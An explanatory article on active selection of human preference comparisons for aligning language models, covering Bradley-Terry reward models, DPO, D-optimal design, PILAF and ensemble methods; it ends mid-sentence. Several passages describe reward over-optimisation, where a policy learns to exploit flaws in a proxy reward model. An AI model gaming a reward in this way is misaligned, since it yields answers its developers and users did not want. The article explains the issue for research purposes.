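# Choosing which examples people should judge when aligning a pretrained model

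## How human comparisons train a model, and what active selection changes

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge and skill in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour in a step called alignment training. They usually show people pairs of the model's answers, record which answer they prefer, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. These judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers study how to choose which answers people should judge. They draw on active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. They aim to change the model's behaviour with as few human judgments as possible and to preserve its other abilities, but these two aims can conflict.

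A developer might have a model that writes good code and summarises documents well but helps too readily with dangerous requests. The developer wants to change only how the model handles those requests. The model before this change is the *base model*, which is pretrained and usually already trained to follow instructions.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one human comparison at about $1.30, counting only annotators' pay, so $1,000 buys about 769. A language model can write the conversation and label the pair for one or two cents. Training on too few comparisons can also make a model worse. In the paper's experiments, a judge model preferred summaries by Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 human comparisons. Qwen needed about 6,000 comparisons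 to return to its starting level. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the small training set degraded an existing skill. Two other models, which could barely summarise before training, showed no such drop.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use human judgments to change a model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good human-written answers. They then sample pairs of answers from the resulting model, ask annotators which is better, and use these judgments to fit a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A project that starts from an instruction-tuned model can skip the first step, because someone has already done it.

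The labelling budget is spent on *comparisons*, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response the annotator prefers. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is why Liu and colleagues regard comparisons as the more scalable signal. But each comparison carries little information. As *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) points out, it records which answer is preferred but not by how much.

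To get scores out of such thin data, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so annotators should prefer A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 would raise that to about 95, and no gap would lower it to 50. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

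Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number. Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the formula, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that won and y_l the one that lost. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A. If the annotator picks B it is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger too. This already suggests why it might matter which pairs people see. A label that the reward model predicts with near certainty will, when it arrives as predicted, hardly move the scores at all.

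### Optimising the policy without letting it drift

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, and write it as π(y|x), the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Training the policy on reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model has flaws and the policy can learn to exploit them. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

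maximise (average of r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the policy's responses to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this *KL penalty*: the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy slightly.

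The objective also has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into a single average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm. What remains to minimise is the average of

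log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The denominator looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), fixes that. Call the resulting distribution π_new. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_new) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π_new are identical. So the best policy is

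π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, the new probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B 0.1, while the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, B's probability rises to 0.23. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.45, and with β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, to more than 0.999. Response B is a small example of *conflict*, where a response has a low probability under the base model but a high score from the reward model, or the reverse. One family of selection methods searches for such conflicts.

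Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_new(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss produces a loss on the policy itself:

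loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The expression β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) replaces the score, and researchers call it the *implicit reward*. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one that training has made less likely. However, Liu and colleagues note that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when the main goal is to get the most from each label, as it usually is in active selection.

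### Choosing what to label

RLHF doesn't specify which comparisons annotators see. A developer can draw prompts at random, sample two responses to each and send every pair for labelling. Active learning replaces the random draw with a loop. The developer starts with a pool of unlabelled candidates and a model trained on a few labels. A *selection rule*, or acquisition function, scores each candidate by how useful its label is likely to be. Annotators label the highest-scoring candidates, and the developer retrains the model and uses it in rescoring the pool for the next round.

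Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, ran a simple version of the loop on a classifier for anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. They started with 30 labelled comments, added the 50 that the rule rated highest, and retrained the classifier from scratch. They did this ten times, for a total of 530 labels. Their pool of comments stayed the same throughout. In RLHF the pool usually changes, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the policy generates the responses. Every update changes the available responses, and a label on a response that the current policy would never give is largely wasted.

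Most selection rules favor examples where the reward model is uncertain, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this uncertainty comes in two kinds. The model may have seen too little data, which another label can help fix. Or the two responses may be so close in quality that people would disagree about which is better, in which case the label is little better than random. A rule that takes the pairs with predicted odds nearest to 50:50 will collect many of these near-random labels. Selecting pairs in batches adds another problem, because the fifty highest-scoring candidates may be nearly identical to one another.

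The pool can hold prompts, response pairs, or finished labels. If it holds prompts, the selection rule determines which ones people judge, and therefore which situations the model learns about, but the annotator sees whatever pair of responses the policy happens to give. If it holds response pairs, the rule also determines which responses are compared, which affects how much the model learns from each situation. Thirty sampled responses to one prompt make 435 possible pairs. If an AI model has already labelled everything, the pool holds those labels, and the rule is used to pick out the ones likely to be wrong so that people can correct them. This makes sense only if the AI labels are mostly right and the wrong ones differ from the rest in some way that a rule can detect.

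### Random selection as the baseline

The case for selection is that human labels are expensive and "not all pairs of responses are equally important" (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, 2026). Whether a given rule can find the important pairs has to be tested against *random selection*, in which people label the same number of candidates drawn at random. Without that comparison, an experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing well from the effect of having labels. Random selection also requires no extra computation and yields a sample that resembles the pool, whereas a selection rule is designed to yield one that does not.

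*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review from ecology, where experts' time for identifying species is just as scarce, treats repeated random runs as the minimum standard when testing active selection. This is because the results reported for random selection differ by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, enough to hide a real gain or produce a false one. The review also finds that studies almost never count validation labels as part of the budget.

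Selection rules sometimes fail to beat random selection. Hakimi and colleagues tested four rules, with ten random seeds and four classifiers, on a pool that a language model had already narrowed to comments on immigration. None reliably beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection for DPO on modern language models, though for only one selection strategy.

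### Simulated annotators, proxy reward and gold reward

Running such tests with people would be expensive. A team comparing five selection rules, with three runs each and 10,000 comparisons a run, might need 150,000 labels, or $195,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. Most researchers therefore use a *simulated annotator*, a model that supplies the labels in place of people. Hakimi and colleagues instead paid for human labels on the whole pool once, and revealed each label only when a rule selected that comparison.

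A simulated annotator can be a reasonable substitute for a person on average. The judge model in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed with two human annotators on 72% and 76% of helpfulness comparisons, while the two people agreed with each other on 80%. On summaries, the people agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with each of them slightly more often than that. This was a small check, with 50 comparisons per task and two of the paper's authors as the annotators. But unless the experimenters add noise, a reward model used as an annotator gives the same clear answer every time, even on pairs where people would choose at random. This makes selection rules that favor close pairs look better than they would with human annotators.

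Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for many of these experiments. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, called the *gold reward*. They used this gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained other reward models, nearly all of them much smaller, on those labels. The imperfect scores of these other models are the *proxy reward*. Training then uses only the proxy reward, as it would in real life, but the experimenters can check the gold reward at any time, which would be far more expensive with human judges.

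Gao and colleagues found that as the policy trains against the proxy, the gold reward rises for a while and then falls, even as the proxy reward keeps climbing. By then the policy is producing responses that the proxy overrates, which is called *over-optimisation*. More comparisons made it milder, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did hardly better than chance. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not raise the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their training settings.

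Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put the best achievable gain in gold reward at roughly √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Raising K beyond roughly log M adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Returns to extra labels also fall steeply, with √log M growing by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of the experiments. That is a good reason to want better comparisons and not just more of them. But the theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about their rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, so their law can't be used to estimate how much a good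 selection rule could add.

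## Active reward modelling: choosing comparisons by experimental design

Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take when each one is expensive. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied it to human comparisons in *Reviving The Classics*, which they later retitled *Active Reward Modeling*. Their selection rule scores a set of comparisons by how much its labels would reveal about the reward model.

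### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose that the reward depends linearly on some known features of a response, such as its length or politeness. Then r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights that training has to find. When an annotator compares responses A and B, only the difference between their features matters. Call it d. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance that A wins as

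p = σ(w · d)

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with d as the input.

Let h be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. The log-probability of the label is h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (h − p) d. This slope is the push that the label gives to the weights in training. At the true weights the pushes average zero, because h equals 1 with probability p. Their spread measures how sharply labels can tell one set of weights from another, and statisticians call it the *Fisher information*. Since h has variance p(1 − p), the information in one comparison is

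I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The outer product d dᵀ is a matrix that holds the product of every pair of entries in d. Information is additive across independent comparisons. With enough labels, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

A large feature difference increases d dᵀ, but it usually also makes the outcome predictable, which shrinks p(1 − p). With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the trade-off looks like this:

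| Feature difference | Chance that A wins | p(1 − p) | Information | Comparisons needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 223 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 100 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 495 |

Information peaks at a difference of about 2.4. When the difference is much larger, the outcome is lopsided, and Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. A difference of 0 gives no information because the two responses are identical on the only feature, so the outcome is a coin flip.

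With several features, however, a comparison with predicted odds of 50:50 can be very informative. One response might be much more polite and the other much more accurate, so that their total scores are equal. The annotator's choice then helps show how much politeness is worth relative to accuracy. A rule that selects pairs only because their predicted odds are near 50:50 can't distinguish this pair from two near-copies of the same answer.

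The formula also requires the true weights, which are unknown. Shen and colleagues use the current estimate instead, which can lead to poor choices early on. If the estimate in the one-feature example were 0.4 instead of 1, a difference of 6 would look ideal, since 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Annotators would then label pairs that carry about a fifth as much information as the best ones.

### Choosing a whole batch

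Shen and colleagues score a set of comparisons by adding up the information matrices of the comparisons and taking the determinant of the sum. *D-optimal design* picks the set with the largest determinant. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume shrinks as the determinant grows.

Suppose there are two features, each with a true weight of 1. If two comparisons both differ by 2.4 on the first feature alone, the summed matrix has 0.88 and 0 on its diagonal. Its determinant is 0 because the labels give no information about the second weight. If there is instead one comparison for each feature, again with a difference of 2.4, the diagonal entries are both 0.44 and the determinant is 0.19. Scoring batches by the determinant therefore discourages choosing many near-duplicates.

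Finding the exact best 500 of 20,000 candidates isn't feasible, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start with the whole pool, calculate for each candidate how much the determinant would fall if that candidate counted slightly less, and take the candidates with the largest effect. This loses some of the protection against duplicates, because each candidate is scored against the pool rather than the rest of the batch, so two nearly identical candidates get nearly identical scores. They also test a "past-aware" version, which adds the information from earlier labels.

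Real reward models are not linear in features known in advance. Shen and colleagues used a small network that takes embeddings as input, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They treated the outputs of its last hidden layer as the features, since the final score is linear in those. They retrained the whole network after each batch, so the features changed too. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how well such approximations work for deep reward models.

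### What the experiments found

Shen and colleagues used two sets of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Gold reward models supplied the labels. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and used each selection rule to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. They ran each setup with five random seeds.

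They compared the two D-optimal rules with random selection and five other rules. These included choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50:50, choosing the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, and BatchBALD, a Bayesian method that selects pairs whose labels are likely to reduce uncertainty about the model. They then used each resulting reward model to rank 500 responses to each test prompt, compared the ranking with the gold model's, and checked the gold reward of the top-ranked response.

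Both D-optimal rules did better than the alternatives on both datasets, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues show the label savings only as learning curves, with no overall percentage, so it is hard to estimate how much money the rules would save. A rule that maximises the same determinant without the p(1 − p) factor did worse, which suggests that it helps to avoid predictable outcomes as well as to seek variety. Smaller batches also improved the D-optimal rules' results, and retraining between batches took only minutes.

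In a further experiment, the simulated annotator compared responses to different prompts. In most cases this made every method more efficient, and the rule that picks pairs closest to 50:50 gained the most. But the simulated annotator was a reward model, which can compare any two responses because it gives each one a number. It is much less clear that people can say whether a polite refusal to help with a burglary is better than a good soup recipe. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing responses across prompts requires a single scale of quality. The approach also doesn't carry over directly to DPO, where the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt.

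### Spending labels on undecided pairs

D-optimal design is meant to estimate all the weights precisely, but a developer who only wants to know which response in each pair is better may not need that much precision. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from this observation. Suppose the reward gap almost certainly lies between 1 and 5 in one pair, and between −0.2 and 0.6 in another. The first gap is more uncertain, but it is almost certainly positive. Another label is more useful on the second pair, where we don't yet know which response is better.

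The paper's simpler algorithm therefore scores each pair by

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward gap|

This gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the second, so the second goes to annotators, whereas designs based on width alone would choose the first.

The paper also proves a new kind of guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm. Earlier guarantees were worst-case: they bounded the error by a quantity on the order of d/√T, where d is now the number of features and T the number of labels, however easy the problem was. An instance-dependent guarantee promises fewer labels when the problem is easier. Its main term is

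ρ* = min over labelling plans of [ max over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)² ]

A labelling plan sets the share of labels each pair gets. Pairs with large true gaps need few labels because the estimates of their gaps can be less precise. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels any reliable method needs, and ρ* exceeds the matching term in that bound by at most a constant factor. That factor grows with the largest true gap. It is about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2 but about 51 if gaps can reach 6, so "near-optimal" can be a loose description.

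In one constructed example, each of d comparisons measures a separate weight, and all the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A width-based method spreads its labels almost evenly across the comparisons and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The simpler algorithm stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². If d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the width-based method needs 10,000 labels and the simpler algorithm needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

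On real data the advantage was smaller. The paper tested the simpler algorithm on recorded human choices from Anthropic's data, using a linear reward model on top of frozen embeddings and 50 runs per method. Reward models trained on the algorithm's selections predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random, by D-optimal design or by three other rules. D-optimal design did well at first and then levelled off, while picking the closest pairs started slowly and caught up later. When the reward models were used to choose the best of eight responses, the algorithm's lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

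A more basic weakness is that the guarantee requires the algorithm to rank every pair correctly, including near-ties. As the gap between two items shrinks, ranking them correctly takes more labels, and a mistake does less harm.

### Selecting without a separate reward model

With DPO, there is no reward network whose last hidden layer could supply the features. But the slope of a linear reward with respect to its weights is simply φ, which means that the feature difference d is also a difference between two slopes. Any network has such slopes, including a language model with its implicit reward. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, score each pair by

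√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where g = ∇r(x, A) − ∇r(x, B)

Here ∇r is the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the language model's parameters, and V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already selected. A pair scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The score has no p(1 − p) factor, so such a pair can rank highly even if the model already predicts the preferred response with confidence.

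A language model has billions of parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute slopes only for a small set of added parameters and compress the result to 8,192 numbers. They scale every slope to the same magnitude, because otherwise the length of a response would affect its chance of selection. After each pick they update V, so the next pick in the same batch has to differ from the previous one.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each round offered 3,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on human choices labelled 50 of them. ActiveDPO generally led to higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods. One of those earlier methods, which chooses pairs partly for their large predicted reward gaps, did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. However, the same reward models supplied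 both the labels and the final scores. Lin and colleagues also expect the differences between methods to shrink with larger models and noisier data, and in one of their setups ActiveDPO's lead had disappeared by the last round. The supporting theory is also incomplete. It covers very wide, fully connected networks, and one step has not been proved for the transformers that language models use.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. If this holds more widely, no fixed set of comparisons can be the most informative for every model, and a selection rule should account for the model it is meant to improve.

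### Accuracy where the policy will go

This points to a serious objection to D-optimal design. It is meant to produce accurate weights, but a developer wants a good policy, and some reward errors affect the policy far more than others. The formula for the best policy in the previous section shows why. Suppose that all responses to a prompt deserve a reward of 0, and that the reference model gives one of them with a probability of one in a million. With β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates this response by 2 multiplies its weight by e²⁰, and the best policy under that reward gives it 99.8% of the time. Underrating the response by 2 does no harm, because it only makes a very rare response rarer.

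In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a reward model can have low error on its training data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one. The main cause is that the policy drifts away from that data, and the KL penalty is meant to limit this drift.

A reward model can rank responses with perfect accuracy and still not be useful. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, because the policy then gets only a weak signal to learn from. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. The same reward model can give well-separated scores to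 one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward sometimes trained the policy better than the true reward did, because its scores varied more.

Fisher information can still be useful. Shen and colleagues draw their candidate responses from language models, so no labels go to text that no model would write. But they did not train a policy on the resulting reward models, so their experiments can't show how much of the improvement would remain after policy training.

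### PILAF: changing how the pairs are generated

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, respond to the mismatch by generating response pairs for annotators instead of picking them from a pool. They generate the pairs so that fitting the labels also improves the policy's true objective, the true reward minus the KL penalty.

PILAF requires a policy that has already had some training and therefore differs from the reference model. Half of the pairs are two ordinary samples from this policy. In the other half, one response comes from each of two altered policies:

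π⁺ ∝ π · (π / π_ref)^β and π⁻ ∝ π · (π_ref / π)^β

π⁺ goes a little further in the direction training has already taken, and π⁻ goes part of the way back towards the reference model. In practice, Feng and colleagues apply the change to each token (a word or word fragment) as the model generates it. The effect on one token is slight. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives one of them an 88% chance while the reference model gives it 73%. With β = 0.1, π⁺ gives it 89% and π⁻ gives it 87%. Over hundreds of tokens, these small shifts can add up to noticeably different responses.

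When the current reward gap in a pair is slightly wrong, the DPO loss corrects it in proportion to the error times p(1 − p). The true objective has no such factor, so ordinary sampling gives lopsided pairs too little influence. In its exact form, PILAF's mixture cancels this factor by producing each pair more often, in proportion to 1 / (p(1 − p)). Relative to a tie, a pair with predicted odds of 92:8 turns up about 3.3 times as often as it would under ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues prove that the average DPO update then points in the direction that most improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error. The practical version is approximate because it omits normalising constants that take a lot of computation.

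This is almost the opposite of the chess advice. Selecting by Fisher information disfavours lopsided pairs because each one provides little information, whereas PILAF includes more of them because the policy produces such pairs and the loss would otherwise give them too little weight. D-optimal design reduces error in the weights overall, while PILAF improves accuracy mainly where it most affects the policy's objective.

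Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with Anthropic's prompts and a reward model as the annotator. They collected labels either in one large batch per round or afresh at every training step. The alternatives were ordinary sampling, taking the best and worst of eight responses according to the implicit reward, and a hybrid that pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference model and also uses a modified loss. Higher rewards and lower KL are better:

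| Sampling method | Reward, large batches | KL, large batches | Reward, every step | KL, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| Policy and reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings, and also the best score once the KL penalty was subtracted. With labels at every step, its reward was barely above that of ordinary sampling, and the main benefit was that the policy stayed closer to the reference model. With large batches, it matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues estimate that this saves roughly 40% of the labels and computation, but they had collected all the labels for the round before training began, so they inferred the saving in labels from the training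 curve. Generating the pairs takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

PILAF can't help in the first round of labelling, because the policy and the reference model are still identical and the method reduces to ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues used the same reward model to supply the labels and to score the results, and no people took part. They compared PILAF only with other ways of generating responses, so we don't know whether it would beat D-optimal selection with the same number of labels, or whether using D-optimal selection on pairs that PILAF generates would help.

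## Efficient Exploration at Scale: asking where an ensemble disagrees

D-optimal design scores each comparison using a single estimate of the reward. Another approach is to train an *ensemble* of many small reward models on the same labels, then ask people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete alignment algorithm built around an ensemble at Google DeepMind. In simulations, the algorithm matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, the labels would cost less than $26,000 instead of $260,000.

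### One batch, from responses to updates

The algorithm works through prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. A large shared network, which starts as a copy of the language model, turns each response into an embedding. A hundred small networks, called *heads*, each convert the embedding into a score. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each head's scores for a pair into a probability that the annotator would prefer one response to the other. The algorithm calculates the variance of these 100 probabilities for each pair. For each prompt, it sends only the pair with the largest variance to the annotator.

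The 64 labels then train the reward model's shared network and its main head, which supplies the rewards for training the policy. The same labels train the other 100 heads while the shared network stays fixed. Those heads are used only to choose pairs, and they add less than 5% to a model of about nine billion parameters.

The algorithm next trains the policy on two pairs for each prompt: the pair that the annotator judged, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then generates 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and updates the policy again using the reward model's scores. The improved policy generates the responses for the next batch of labels. The algorithm repeats this loop about 310 times in using 20,000 labels. It generates 32 responses for every label, so it uses extra computation to save annotators' time.

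### Toss-ups and disputed pairs

Kaufmann and colleagues' warning about two kinds of uncertainty explains why the rule looks at variance and not at how close the predicted odds are to 50:50. Suppose there are only four heads, and they predict the chance that the first response wins in three pairs:

| Pair | The four predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical answers | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
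| Two very different answers | 10%, 20%, 80%, 90% | 50% | 0.125 |
| A good answer and a bad one | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 |

All the heads predict that annotators would split evenly on the first pair, so neither label would favor one head's prediction over another's. The average prediction for the second pair is also 50%, but the heads' predictions conflict, so a label would count against about half of them.

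The difference can be written as a sum. If p is one head's prediction and p̄ is the average over all heads, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The average of p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which head was right, called *aleatoric* or irreducible uncertainty. The variance is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which head is right, called *epistemic* or reducible uncertainty, and more labels can shrink it. The total is 0.25 for both pairs, but it is all aleatoric for the toss-up, while for the disputed pair it is 0.125 aleatoric and 0.125 epistemic.

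Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." An annotator's choice between the first two would provide almost no information about what people want, while choosing between the second two means deciding which answer is right. But the researchers chose these examples with the initial reward model, before it was trained on any labels. Its heads were still random functions of the embeddings, so high variance mostly meant that two responses had very different embeddings. The variance can reflect what the labels have and haven't settled only after the model has trained on some.

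The heads can also be wrong when their variance is low. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) tested this in *AERO* with a related method that uses 20 heads. They took prompts on which the heads largely agreed about the best response, picked the pair of responses with the most confident average prediction, and compared the predicted winner with the choice of a separate reward model that served as the annotator. The two matched on 76.4% of 6,381 pairs, so the ensemble was fairly confident and wrong on nearly a quarter of them. Random labelling noise can't explain the mismatches, because this annotator always gives the same answer to the same pair. The check covered only the first 100 rounds of training, and agreement may improve later. Still, a rule that selects pairs with high variance will tend to miss errors that all the heads share.

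### Keeping the heads different

If 100 heads learn from the same labels, they may make nearly the same predictions even about responses unlike any that people have judged. The variance would then be close to zero where labels are most needed. Asghari and colleagues prevent this with *randomised prior networks*. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks: a prior network, which keeps its random initial weights, and a differential network, which learns from the labels.

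Suppose the labels show that polite refusals beat rude ones by a reward gap of 2. One head's prior network gives a gap of 1 and another's gives −0.5. The first differential network learns to add 1 and the second to add 2.5, so both heads arrive at 2. Now take a pair of poems, when nobody has labelled any poetry. The prior networks might give gaps of 1.5 and −1, and the differential networks haven't learned to correct them. If the differential networks add roughly zero, one head predicts that the first poem wins 82% of the time and the other predicts 27%, so the variance is high.

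A model with this kind of built-in variation is called an *epistemic neural network*. It takes an extra input, which here is a number that picks a head. Setting it to 0 picks the main head, and the spread of outputs across settings 1 to 100 represents reducible uncertainty.

Other ensembles keep their heads different by penalising each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate reward uncertainty, including an ensemble of this type, and finds none consistently best. Small heads on a fixed network did much better when that network had been trained as a reward model than when it came from a general language model. Asghari and colleagues start from a general language model, but their shared network keeps learning through the main head, so this result applies to their method only in part. To the extent that it does, the uncertainty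 estimates should be worst at the start, when the algorithm chooses the first examples to be labelled.

*RewardUQ* also notes a problem with measuring the spread of raw scores. One head could add 5 to every score and fit the labels equally well, which would make the ensemble look uncertain about everything. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by taking the variance of predicted choices, where any such constant cancels.

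### The affirmative nudge

The algorithm trains the policy using the main head's probability p that a response beats the other one in its pair. It raises or lowers the log-probability of the response in proportion to p − ½. If p is 70% for one response, that response gets a signal of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. A penalty on distance from a moving average of the policy's earlier parameters limits how much the policy changes.

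Earlier online algorithms improve for a while under updates of this kind and then collapse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a version from before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both remedies gave lower win rates in their experiments. They instead add a small positive constant ε to every signal, which becomes

p − ½ + ε

Asghari and colleagues call this constant the *affirmative nudge*. They don't publish the value they used, but with ε = 0.05, for example, the two signals above would become +0.25 and −0.15.

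The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works either, but a plausible reason is the way the policy samples. When it generates candidate responses, it picks each token from its five most likely options. Without the nudge, the positive and negative signals in a pair cancel, so on average they do little to keep probability on those five options. Probability can then shift to the many thousands of other tokens, which the policy never samples and the reward model never scores. The nudge makes everything the policy samples more likely, which moves probability back towards the likely tokens.

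### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not been through RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects including writing, coding, maths and science. To simulate the annotators, they used a reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. The simulator sampled each choice with the Bradley-Terry probability, so close pairs produced noisy labels, as they would with people. The team measured progress by win rate, which is the simulator's average probability of choosing the trained policy's response over the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

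They compared four algorithms:

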